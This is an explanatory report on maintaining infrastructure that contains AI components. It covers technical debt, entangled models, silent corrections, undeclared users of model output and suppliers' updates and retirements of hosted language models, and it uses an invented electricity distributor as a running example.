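# Maintaining infrastructure that contains AI components

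## What upkeep means for systems that contain AI

Hospitals, banks, transport operators, public agencies and utilities now run many of their services on systems that contain AI components. An AI component is a part whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. It may be a small statistical model that forecasts a town's electricity use for the next day, or a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, that summarises written reports. Some of the upkeep these components need is the same as for any software. The rest is needed because the world keeps changing after a model enters service, so the data that shaped it become out of date.

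People who depend on these services need operators to remain able to detect and correct failures as AI components accumulate. Detection and correction draw on different resources. *Oversight capacity* is the people, skill, time, data and authority an organization has for noticing that a component is failing. *Correction capacity* is its ability to fix the component, roll it back to an earlier version, replace it or do without it. An organization can have either without the other. In a hospital, for example, nurses might see that a model for spotting sepsis has begun to miss cases but be unable to correct the failure, because only the supplier can change the model and nobody has kept up the paper checklist that came before it. A bank might be able to switch off its fraud model in a minute but never do so, because nobody there has time to look at the model's mistakes.

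### Infrastructure, maintenance and repair

In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) concluded that a thing becomes infrastructure only in relation to what people do with it. A cook uses the household water supply to make dinner, a plumber works on the same pipes, and a city planner treats them as one of many factors in a plan. Star and Ruhleder therefore thought it misleading to picture infrastructure as whatever lies underneath, like rails under a train or pipes under a street. They had spent three years studying a computer system for linking some 1,400 biologists who worked on one species of tiny worm, and had interviewed and observed more than 100 of them at 25 laboratories. Although most said they liked the system, most had not signed on to it.

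The same holds for a forecasting model. The engineer who retrains it works on it, while a control-room operator reads a number off a screen and may not know that a model produced it. The people who rely most on a component can therefore be in a poor position to question it.

Star and Ruhleder listed eight properties of infrastructure. For example, it sits inside other structures, reaches beyond a single site or event, and inherits the strengths and limits of whatever came before it. The best known property is that people normally do not see infrastructure until it breaks, such as when a server goes down, a bridge washes out or the lights go off. In *The Ethnography of Infrastructure*, Star added that much of it, including plugs, standards and bureaucratic forms, is "mundane to the point of boredom".

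AI components fit the idea that infrastructure is invisible better than the idea that breakdown reveals it. Everyone on the road learns at once that a bridge has washed out, but a forecasting model that has gone wrong usually still returns a number on time and in the usual format, only less accurate than before. An operator who waits for a visible breakdown may wait a long time. *Now You See It* (2021), an article on users and maintainers of infrastructure, questions more generally whether breakdown is such a good way to learn about infrastructure. It contrasts the idea that a technology functions because of how it was designed and produced with the idea that people keep it functioning through constant maintenance and repair. The second idea suits a learned model well, since good test results at launch don't guarantee good performance the following winter.

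*Maintenance* is the continuing work that keeps a system doing its job, including work done before anything fails. For AI, according to *AI Maintenance as Care, Respect, and Guardianship*, an essay by Pendergrast and Pendergrast for the AI Now Institute, this requires staff to monitor outputs, adjust the system, keep the code current, fix bugs and manage the data sets. A database that nobody updates shows the world only as it was at one moment. The maps a self-driving car uses, for example, need steady upkeep, and so do the roads they describe. The essay also counts documentation as maintenance when it lets outsiders audit the system, and it allows for maintainers deciding that a system should be taken out of service.

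Their example of neglect is the 2018 Camp Fire in California, which killed 85 people and did not involve AI. The likely cause was a faulty transmission line. The utility, PG&E, had for years failed to maintain and inspect its lines properly, including the tower where the fire began. A utility that now uses a model to decide which towers to inspect first must maintain the model's ranking as well as the towers, because a bad ranking can leave a bad tower uninspected for years.

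*Repair* is work that restores a system, and the arrangements around it, after something has stopped working as expected. Those arrangements include staff routines, records and agreements about who is on call at night. The line between repair and maintenance is blurry in any trade, and Pendergrast and Pendergrast note that maintenance of AI systems also overlaps heavily with design and testing. Retraining a forecasting model every March on the past year's data is maintenance, while retraining it in July because last week's forecasts were badly off is repair, though engineers may run the same commands both times.

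### Technical debt

Programmers describe deferred upkeep as *technical debt*, the future work that somebody creates by accepting a shortcut or dependency today. The comparison comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who wrote in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." His company sold software to managers of short-term securities. New kinds of security kept appearing and customers wanted quick changes, so the team grew its program out of a working prototype and rewrote the older sections many times. In a 2009 video, transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham recalled that he needed a way to explain the rewriting to his boss and chose a financial analogy because they made financial software.

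The team borrows time by shipping a program before it fully understands the problem, which gives it experience with real customers sooner. The interest is the extra effort of working with code that no longer matches what the team has learned. Suppose the first version of such a program assumes that every security pays out once, at the end of its term, because the first customers hold only that kind. Then a customer buys one that pays every quarter, and a programmer adds an exception. Every new report and calculation then has to allow for the exception, and so takes a little longer to write. The team repays the loan by restructuring the program around what it now knows, which programmers call refactoring.

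Some debt of this kind is sensible because a team often has to put an imperfect program into use to learn what it should have been. Cunningham wrote that a little debt speeds development as long as the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite. He likened working everything out in detail before programming to paying in full up front. He worried about debt that nobody repays. With such debt, the program grows until no one can master it, each programmer specializes, and eventually the whole engineering organization can come to a standstill. In the video, he compared this to a credit card on which the interest takes up all of a person's income. He also said that, contrary to a common misreading, he had never meant to excuse sloppy code, because a team can refactor later only if the code clearly shows what its writers were thinking at the time.

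*Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that teams take on technical debt well after the first version, and for many reasons, not all of them bad. The software writer Martin Fowler sorts debts by whether a team took them on deliberately and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. In *Technical Debt*, Fowler also argues that the comparison with loans often misleads people. Teams that skimp on quality to deliver faster can end up delivering later than they would have with more care, and Fowler thinks this happens within weeks, not months. If so, skimping saves time for a much shorter period than the word "loan" suggests. Technical debt also differs from a loan in that nobody sends the team a statement of the balance, and this difference matters more for AI.

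### Why learned systems are quick to build and costly to keep

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied the metaphor of technical debt to AI in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argued that teams can build and deploy a machine-learning system fairly quickly and cheaply, but then find it difficult and expensive to maintain. They added that a learned system has all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others of its own.

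Programmers keep ordinary software manageable by dividing it into modules and specifying what output each module should give for a given kind of input. As long as a module meets its specification, a programmer can rewrite the inside of it without consulting the people who maintain the rest. This only works if somebody can write the specification down. Engineers use machine learning in just those cases where they cannot, because no set of rules captures what they want without reference to outside data. For example, nobody can write out what makes a message spam, or how a heatwave on a public holiday affects demand for power. Engineers collect examples instead and use them in place of a specification.

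A model's behaviour can change when its data change, even if no programmer has touched the code. Developers of downstream systems have no written guarantee of what the model will output, so they fit their systems to the outputs they observe, quirks included. A change in one module can therefore affect others despite the boundary between them. Sculley and colleagues trace several problems to weak boundaries and the data that flow across them, including entanglement (a change to one input, setting or model alters the behaviour of others), undeclared consumers (systems or people that use a model's output without its owners knowing) and feedback loops (a model's output changes the data on which it, or another model, is later trained or judged).

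This kind of debt lies in the relations between parts, so an engineer can read every line of code and miss it. The usual remedies, such as better unit tests or deleting dead code, reduce debt in the code but not between the parts. The model may also be a small share of what needs maintaining. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. They mostly discuss the upkeep of a single model, but add that mature systems may run dozens or hundreds at the same time.

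All this is the argument of experienced engineers, who did not count hours of upkeep or compare learned systems with ordinary ones of similar size. They say that technical debt has no strict metric a team could track over time, and their acknowledgments credit the "accumulated folk wisdom" of colleagues. They instead propose that a team ask itself questions, such as how quickly a newcomer can get up to speed, or whether improving one model makes others worse. They also warn that a team's speed today does not prove its debt is low, because the full effects appear only later. This advice is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, since a slow team counts as evidence for it and a fast team does not count against it. Google's systems in 2015 also differed in scale and staffing from those of a typical hospital or water company.

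The core of the argument, about specification, does not depend on Google's size, and it seems to apply at least as strongly to large language models. An organization that rents a language model usually has not seen the data it was trained on. The organization can write instructions for the model and test the results, but it cannot write down in advance everything a good summary of a report should contain.

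### An invented example: an electricity distributor

The following company is invented. It is a regional electricity distributor that carries power from the high-voltage grid to about 600,000 homes and businesses, and it uses four AI components:

- A **demand forecaster** predicts the load on each substation, hour by hour, for the next few days. The company's own engineers trained it on weather and past consumption.
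- A **fault-risk model**, also built in-house, ranks transformers, cables and switches by how likely they are to fail. Its inputs are the age of the equipment, inspection records, past faults and the demand forecast.
- A **crew scheduler**, which the company bought from a software supplier, uses the ranking and the forecast to decide which crew goes where.
- A **language model**, which the company rents from an AI developer, condenses the fault reports that crews write in the field. The summaries go to the control room and into the maintenance records.

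Engineers also use the maintenance records to retrain the fault-risk model. Suppose a crew replaces a fuse on a transformer and mentions, near the end of a long report, that a connector is corroding. The summary covers the fuse but leaves out the corrosion. The data for the next retraining then lists the transformer as sound, so the retrained model ranks it low for risk and the scheduler sends crews elsewhere, without any component producing an error message.

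To catch this, someone would need a free afternoon to compare summaries with the original reports, and enough knowledge of transformers to see that the corrosion mattered. To fix it, the company would also need to have kept the original reports and an earlier version of the ranking, and to have planners who can still draw up an inspection list without the model.

The components are close to what utilities already use. Electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and decide which maintenance comes first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), a report in the trade publication Utility Dive. Utilities in New York State use it to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers, according to the public radio report *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026). Arizona is at an earlier stage. The state's regulator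 asked electricity, gas and water companies what they do with AI in planning and forecasting, storm response and buying equipment (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2026, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*). The request shows where a regulator expects to find AI, which is weaker evidence than a finding that companies use it there.

On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electricity utilities, citing the risk of a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities must now report on their AI twice a year and state whether each use involves classical machine learning or generative AI, the family that includes language models. They had 60 days for the first filing, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*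 (2026). The regulators presumably had no inventory of these uses before they requested one. Rory Christian, chairman of the state's Public Service Commission, said that some of the utilities' work with AI had already benefited New Yorkers and that new tools bring risks. National Grid, a large utility, promised to supply the inventory.

A regulator can use an inventory to see which models exist, but a utility cannot use it to find out what a model did on a particular day. Wilden quotes an expert who thinks most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why, though this is one person's judgement rather than a survey finding. If it holds for the invented distributor, an engineer who finds the corroded connector after the transformer fails cannot tell whether the crew never reported the corrosion or the language model omitted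 it, and so does not know whether to fix the crew's reporting or the model.

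## Why changing one part changes the others

Even when engineers know which component is at fault, fixing it can break another because the components are entangled. Entanglement starts inside a single model, where the weight that training gives each input depends on all the other inputs.

Suppose the electricity distributor's demand forecaster uses temperature readings from two weather stations, A and B. Each has a typical error of 1 degree, and the errors are independent, so training gives each station half the weight. Then the instrument at A begins to wear out and its typical error doubles. The best weight for a reading is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error, so the next retraining gives A 20% of the weight and B 80%, although nothing about B has changed. Adding or removing a station also changes the weights. If the engineers add a third station as good as B, the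 weights become about 11%, 44% and 44%.

Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They extend it to the settings that control learning, the way engineers select and sample the data, and the threshold at which training stops. If engineers include more storm days to improve the forecaster's storm predictions, its forecasts for calm days will also change. The slogan is an exaggeration, since many changes have effects too small to matter, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones.

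Repeating the training can change a model's answers. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, trained a simple credit-risk model twice on identical data, varying only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Across 25 pairs, the models averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second model got wrong about 5.5% of the cases the first had got right.

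### A correction that causes a failure

Models become entangled through their outputs. Suppose the forecaster predicts demand 10 MW too low for one of the distributor's districts and is otherwise exact. The crew scheduler, trained on past forecasts and records of days when the company needed extra crews, has learned to call standby crews whenever the forecast exceeds 90 MW. True demand is then above 100 MW, which is when the company needs them, so the system works without anyone knowing about the bias.

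Daily peak demand in the district is normally distributed with a mean of 80 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW. The scheduler calls crews when the forecast reaches 90 MW. Because the forecaster reads 10 MW low, this happens when true demand reaches 100 MW, two standard deviations above the mean, which occurs on about 2.3% of days, or eight days a year. Then an engineer removes the bias, and the forecaster does better on every test of it alone. But the scheduler still calls crews at a forecast of 90 MW, which now corresponds to a true demand of 90 MW, only one standard deviation above the mean. It now calls crews on about 15.9% of days, or 58 a year, and on some 50 of those days the crews have nothing to do.

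The company would probably notice the wage bill, but it might not notice the opposite case. If the forecaster had read 10 MW too high, the scheduler would have learned a threshold of 110 MW. After the correction, it would call extra crews only when true demand passed 110 MW, and about 94% of the days that needed them would go without. Only eight days a year need extra crews, so people could take a long time to see a pattern.

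Sculley and colleagues warn of silent corrections of this kind. The engineers can repair the damage by retraining the scheduler, but they must first run the corrected forecaster over the past days. The stored forecasts are all 10 MW too low, so a scheduler retrained on them will learn the old threshold again.

### Correction cascades and ensembles

Sometimes teams build this kind of dependency on purpose. Suppose the forecaster's predictions are too low for a seaside resort. Rebuilding it would take months, so an engineer trains a small model that takes the forecast and learns how much to add. A year later, another team wants forecasts for the resort's car chargers and trains a second small model to adjust the output of the first. This is a *correction cascade*, a chain of models, each trained to adjust the output of the one before.

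If somebody now improves the original forecaster so that its forecasts for the resort are no longer too low, the first correction still adds its usual amount, and the second adjusts a number that is now too high. Sculley and colleagues call the end state an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any single component's accuracy makes the whole system worse. They recommend either giving the original model extra inputs that distinguish the cases, such as whether a substation serves a resort, or building a separate model. Both take more work at the start than a quick correction.

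Improving one member of an *ensemble*, which combines the predictions of several models, can make the whole ensemble worse, even though no member takes another's output as input. Ensembles often work well because their members make different mistakes, which partly cancel. Suppose the company averages two forecasts, each with a typical error of 4 MW. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of about 2.8 MW. The team then rebuilds one forecaster using the weather feed that the other already uses. Its own error falls to 3 MW, but the two now tend to be wrong on the same days, with a correlation of 0.8. For errors *s*₁ and *s*₂ with correlation *r*, the squared error of the average is (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + 2*rs*₁*s*₂)/4, which here gives an error of about 3.3 MW, up from 2.8 MW. Even the best possible reweighting only reduces the error to about 3 MW.

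Language models can lose their independence in a similar way. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) cites an experiment in which tests that a model wrote alongside a program caught 25% of faults, while tests written after the program caught 14%. Presumably some of the program's mistakes carried over into the later tests.

### When retraining does not help

In the standby-crew example, retraining the scheduler on the right data solves the problem. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that retraining does not always work. It defines a *self-defeating improvement* as a new version of a model that does better on its own test but makes at least one model further down the chain do worse, even after engineers have retrained the downstream model to work with the new version.

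To explain how this can happen, they take the gap between the downstream model's error and the lowest error any system could reach, and split it into three parts:

- **Upstream error** would remain even with the best conceivable downstream model, because the upstream output lacks something the task needs. An image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which is bad for a second model that has to identify breeds.
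- **Downstream approximation error** arises because engineers choose the downstream model from a limited family. If it can only separate two classes with a straight line, a more accurate upstream model may place the classes where no straight line will do.
- **Downstream estimation error** comes from limited data and imperfect training. The improved upstream output may call for a more complicated downstream model than the available examples can pin down.

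An improvement can defeat itself only if at least one of these grows. When two upstream models feed a third, Wu and colleagues add a *compatibility error*, because the best version of each upstream model depends on the other. The two upstream models may make opposite errors that the third has learned to use, so perfecting one model removes information the third was using.

Wu and colleagues experimented on a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. One model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them. Nearer objects shift more. A fixed program turns the shifts into a 3D map, which other models use to detect cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues replaced the first model with one that cut the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. On a standard score where higher is better, one car detector fell from 39.9 to 38.8 and another from 33.6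 to 32.8. One pedestrian detector fell from 34.4 to 27.6, while the other stayed at about 43.

Car detection probably got worse because the new model was better at short range but worse at long range, and most cars were far away. The drop in pedestrian detection is more surprising, since the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the map had improved. Noise in the distant part of the map probably made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained only on nearby pedestrians, the better map improved detection, though the worse-hit detector then scored 34.2, no higher than its original score.

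This proves that self-defeating improvements can occur in a realistic system, but gives little evidence of how common they are. Wu and colleagues note that upstream improvements often help downstream. In the case of the cars, the upstream model also seems to have been tested on the wrong thing, since the old version had been trained to get distances right and the new one had not. But a team that supplies a model to many others often has no way to know which errors matter to each of them.

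### Updates that are better on average

People adapt to a model's mistakes too. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, reports a study in which people worked with an AI adviser for 150 rounds and learned when it tended to be wrong. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. If the new version made mistakes where the old one had been reliable, the teams did worse even though the adviser was more accurate. *Backward-compatible* updates, which preserve what the old version got right, improved team performance. The company's oversight depends partly on control-room operators knowing when to doubt a forecast, and an update can make some of that knowledge out of date.

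Srivastava and colleagues proposed two scores for how compatible an updated model is with the old one. One is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps, and the other is the share of the new model's mistakes that the old one also made. In their simulated example, an accounts department scans receipts for fake company names such as "Nlke", spelled with a lower-case L. The character-recognition team retrains its model on a larger but messier data set, in which people have sometimes confused "l" with "i" and "0" with "o". Average accuracy rises from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 falls from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on capital Z falls from 79% to 21%, although nobody had mislabelled it. The estimated chance of misreading "Nlke", and so missing the fraud, rises from 55% to 86%. Srivastava and colleagues chose the labelling errors to demonstrate the problem, and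 they accept that lost compatibility may do no harm if the cases that the update breaks are rare in practice.

The problem persists with recent language models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the instructions fixed while swapping successive versions of models that grade how well a text answers a search query. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Whether the newer model was an improvement therefore depended on the instructions, even though they had not changed.

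### Pipelines of language models

Many newer systems chain several language models together, each with its own job. Changing even the format of the messages between them can affect the system's accuracy. Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, ran a five-role pipeline on school mathematics problems with a small open model. It scored 45% when the roles exchanged messages in a structured data format and 82% when they used plain text. The same model working alone scored 75%.

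In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) used records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain and split diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting the results and naming the illness. The pipeline built from the best model for each step got 67.7% of diagnoses right, against 77.4% for the best of the other pipelines. The first pipeline invented test results in 14% of cases, usually a sign that the diagnosing model had received too little information. The better pipeline, which used two of the same models in different roles, did so in 0.4% of cases.

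Part of this failure came from how Bedi and colleagues chose the components. They picked the test-ordering model by a ratio that is high when a model covers the medical guidelines with few tests, and across all their systems that ratio had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis. The study also covered only patients from one hospital who had one of four conditions. Still, the diagnosing model scored 78% when it did all three jobs itself, and that score was a poor predictor of how it would do with another model's test orders.

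By contrast, *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that a pipeline often improves as each of its parts improves. Its method of choosing a model for each step beat using one model throughout by 5% to 70%. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues judged each candidate with the rest of the pipeline in place, while Bedi and colleagues chose theirs on separate scores. Chen and colleagues also say that the conditions behind their mathematical guarantee do not always hold.

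A repair can also make such a pipeline perform worse. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a four-step customer-service pipeline and found that the step that picks the next tool caused the most trouble. Adding five examples of corrected mistakes to its instructions made the results worse with two of three model families and left the third about the same. Correcting an earlier step, which rewrites the customer's request, worked better. Yoon and Kim suggest that later steps adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones, as the scheduler did to the biased forecast. But performance improved a lot when they supplied the right tool choice, which fits this explanation poorly. The five examples may instead have led the step to make worse choices.

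A model can also continue to influence a system after it is replaced. Many agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, keep notes from earlier sessions. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that a new model may interpret these notes differently. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a larger model that was given a smaller model's history checked its work less than it otherwise would, and almost as little as the smaller model did.

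### Remedies and what they cost

The quickest remedy is for the distributor to freeze the old version of the model, keep feeding its biased forecast to the scheduler, and give everyone else the corrected one. Sculley and colleagues warn that frozen versions go stale and that somebody has to maintain every copy. The control room would have two forecasts for the same district, 10 MW apart. If the model is rented, the arrangement lasts only as long as the supplier keeps the old version available.

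A company can also run both versions and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with small open language models, sending 10% of requests to the old version. No single warning sign reliably predicted which answers an update would break. The old version also gets some things wrong that the new one gets right, so only one of the three cases they describe in detail gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

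Isolated models share no parts. This suits problems that divide naturally, such as districts with little in common, but each model has less data to learn from and the company has more models to maintain. If the company later combines their outputs, it again relies on the models making different errors.

Joint retraining, in which engineers train the whole chain towards the final result, comes closest to removing the cause, but it is often impossible. Wu and colleagues list the obstacles: an outside provider may own one of the models, the training data may be stored in different places, some models need updating every few hours and others rarely, and one upstream model may serve hundreds of others with conflicting needs. The distributor cannot retrain its supplier's scheduler or its rented language model.

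The remaining option is testing, and Sculley and colleagues suggest scoring a model separately on slices of the data, such as storm days or a single substation. This catches a problem only if someone thinks of the right slice beforehand. When Srivastava and colleagues corrupted the labels of comedies in a set of film reviews, there was a range in which accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. Comparing the old and new models case by case would reveal the drop without anyone naming comedies in advance, but it requires a test set with known answers and someone to read through the cases that only the new model gets wrong.

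Testing changes one at a time is not enough. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for spotting faked medical images that accepted seven changes in one batch. Each was safe alone, but together they reversed the system's balance between catching fakes and clearing real images, and ten further rounds of updates did not restore it. Testing every combination of seven changes would take 128 runs. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers of coding agents for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, and one said that a full test after every change would be prohibitively expensive.

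The distributor would probably get the most for its effort from a replay. Before releasing the corrected forecaster, engineers run a year of past demand through it and the unchanged scheduler, then count the call-out days. A jump from eight days to 58 would be hard to miss. The company needs only the old demand records, a copy of the scheduler it can run offline, and someone who knows that eight is about right.

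### How far this differs from ordinary software

Much of this happens in ordinary software too. If a programmer had seen the biased forecasts and set a threshold of 90 in a handwritten scheduler, correcting the forecaster would have caused the same 50 wasted call-outs. Making one software module faster can also expose a timing fault in another, so Wu and colleagues overstate the case when they write that improving a well-designed module is guaranteed to improve the whole system.

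AI components can also interact less strongly than "changes everything" suggests. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model, such as planning, memory and access to tools. The full set never clearly beat the best smaller set, and with one small model on one task, tool access alone scored 0.233 against 0.177 for all five. But a formula that gave each addition the same effect regardless of which others were present explained 92% of the variation between combinations for that model and task. The penalty for using all five also shrank to almost nothing with the strongest model tested. However, these additions had not been trained on one another's outputs, unlike the scheduler, which was trained on the forecasts.

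The clearest difference is how engineers find the dependency. In a handwritten scheduler, the number 90 is in the code, perhaps with a comment, and standard tools can list the programs that call the forecaster. Sculley and colleagues found that tools for tracing data dependencies are far less common. In a learned scheduler, the threshold may not exist as a number anywhere, because it results from many weights combined and may vary with the season or day of the week. An engineer could read all the scheduler's code and still not know that it depends on the forecaster being wrong.

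## Unrecorded users of a model's output and changes made by suppliers

The distributor's engineers know that the crew scheduler uses the demand forecast, even if they don't know exactly how. But a model can also have undeclared consumers, which are users of its output that nobody has recorded.

### How an undeclared consumer arises

Every night the distributor's fault-risk model writes a score between 0 and 1 for each transformer, cable and switch to a shared database table, which the crew scheduler reads. An analyst in the purchasing team has to decide how many spare transformers to order. She finds the table, sees that high scores mean high risk, and builds a spreadsheet that allows one spare for every ten transformers scoring above 0.7. There are 200, so she orders 20. This works better than the old method of repeating last year's order, and the team keeps using it. She doesn't tell the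 engineers, because she didn't change their systems or need permission.

Two years later the engineers notice that the scores are too high. Far fewer than 70% of the transformers that score 0.7 fail within a year. They rescale the scores to match the real chance of failure, which doesn't change the ranking. The scheduler uses only the ranking, so it sends the same crews to the same places and every test passes. But only 20 transformers now score above 0.7, so the spreadsheet orders two spares. This looks like a saving to the purchasing team. New transformers take a year to arrive, so the company will probably discover the mistake when a storm destroys more transformers than the company has in stock.

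Retiring the model could be worse. The last scores would stay in the table, and the spreadsheet would go on ordering parts from them.

Sculley and colleagues say that engineers naturally use the most convenient signal, especially when a deadline is close. They warn that undeclared consumers can make it much harder to change a model, even to improve it. They also consider it a bad sign when a system stores predictions as bare numbers, without recording which model made them or how to use them. A note on the column that the scores were good only for ranking might have stopped the analyst, or at least led her to ask the engineers.

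### Why compilers miss data dependencies

A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, has to find every function the code calls. If a programmer deletes a function that another file still needs, the compiler stops and reports which file needs it. The purchasing spreadsheet only reads a table and doesn't call any of the model's code. The table's name is in a file that no compiler reads.

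Sculley and colleagues describe a tool that does a similar job for data. Engineers label each data source and model input, and automatic checks confirm that every dependency has its labels, so a team can trace who uses a source or input before deleting it. The tool helps only with systems that use it. A list of users also would not have been enough to prevent the purchasing team's problem. The rescaled scores were still numbers between 0 and 1, so somebody would also have had to ask the analyst what she took 0.7 to mean.

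Changes to a model's inputs can also go unnoticed. An input is unstable if its behaviour changes over time, either because another model produces it or because a different team owns it and can change it at any time. Suppose the field crews switch from a five-point scale for equipment condition to a three-point one, so that a 3, which used to mean average, now means the worst. The fault-risk model accepts the new numbers without an error and rates the worst equipment as average.

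Inputs that a model barely needs are also a risk. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that changes its product numbering and, to ease the transition, keeps both the old and new numbers in a model's data. New products get only a new number, but the model still relies on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which causes problems for the model's maintainers.

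Inputs that add little or nothing to a model's accuracy accumulate in several ways. A newer input makes an old one redundant and nobody notices, a team on a deadline adds a group of inputs that helps overall without testing each one, or someone keeps an input for a tiny gain in accuracy. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly retraining the model with each input left out in turn to find the unnecessary ones. For a model with 80 inputs, this takes 80 extra training runs. The test can also mislead when two inputs carry the same information, because removing either one does no harm but removing both does.

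Problems with data often take a long time to surface. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who built AI for areas such as health and conservation in India, East and West Africa and the United States. They use the term *data cascades* for compounding events in which data problems cause harm later. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* describes these as data issues that turn into technical debt over time. Sambasivan and colleagues found cascades to be invisible, delayed and often avoidable, and blame the low status of data work compared with building models. They put the prevalence of cascades at 92%, based on interviewees' accounts of their own projects. This shows that the experience was common in this group in 2021, but not how many AI systems have the problem or how much damage it does.

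### Models that belong to someone else

When the distributor rents a language model, it is in the same position as its own purchasing analyst, because the model's owner doesn't know what the distributor relies on. The AI developer runs the model on its own computers, and the distributor's software sends the model fault reports over the internet. The developer knows that it has a customer, but not that the control room's software expects every summary to begin with the name of a substation.

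A supplier can change a hosted model in place. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two dated versions of the models behind ChatGPT and found that their behaviour had shifted. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites their study as early large-scale evidence of the problem. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) reports that suppliers still update hosted models without changing the version. But Microsoft, which sells access to many companies' models, says that the models it lists as ready for general use are fixed. It also says that security patches don't affect their answers, though customers have to take both claims largely on trust.

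Suppliers announce when they will retire a model, but their terms vary widely. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, though it reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, six months after the announcement. Versions of a model that customers have trained themselves are retired at the same time. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its model-testing tool, so some customers have had to move their tests as well as their models.

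Under the terms in its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before requests to a model start failing. On 23 November 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would stop on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. It emails customers who use the model through its own service, but tells those who use it through a cloud company to check the dates themselves. Amazon and Google set the dates for their own platforms.

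Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best available. It then moves standard customers to the new model automatically. Customers who opt out lose service on the retirement date. Public agencies on its government cloud typically have one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives.

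Google has begun to redirect requests for some Gemini models to other models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it started sending every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September it said that its older 2.5 models were not being retired and would remain available until further notice. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Releasebot's collection of Google's announcements, the company announced on 2 November that it would redirect requests for two of the 2.5 models, and did so on 1 December. The replacements don't accept all the settings that the original models did.

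Redirecting requests keeps a service running, which matters in a control room. But it also removes the error message that would have alerted the customer to the change. The distributor's software would keep requesting the old model by name and receive answers from a different one.

### What customers do when a model retires

Many customers move off a retired model only after it has been shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved software off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By Kim's estimate, developers made 82% of these moves after the shutdown date. Only 9% of the late moves came within a week of the shutdown, and 55% came within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of moves were late both the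 first time and afterwards.

A late change doesn't always mean that a service broke. Two reviewers read a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to something in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and most of the rest as tidying up lists of models. Some of the projects were probably dormant. Kim's sample also consists of public code, much of it presumably written by hobbyists and small teams, and a utility with an engineer on call should do better.

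Longer notice seems to help, but the evidence depends heavily on one case. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close one of its services, only 13% of the moves were late, against 89% for Anthropic's retirements, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. Kim calls the length of notice the policy most clearly associated with whether software breaks, but points out that leaving the OpenAI service meant rewriting code, which may itself have encouraged planning. In four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, between 59% and 97% of moves were late, compared with 79% to 97% in four Anthropic retirements with about 60 days' notice.

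In 8% of the genuine moves that the reviewers checked, the failure was easy to miss because the software had caught the error and carried on with an empty result, an apology or a made-up answer. For example, an app for identifying dog breeds labelled every dog a golden retriever. If the distributor's software files a blank summary whenever the language model doesn't respond, the maintenance records will make it look as though there was nothing to report about those faults.

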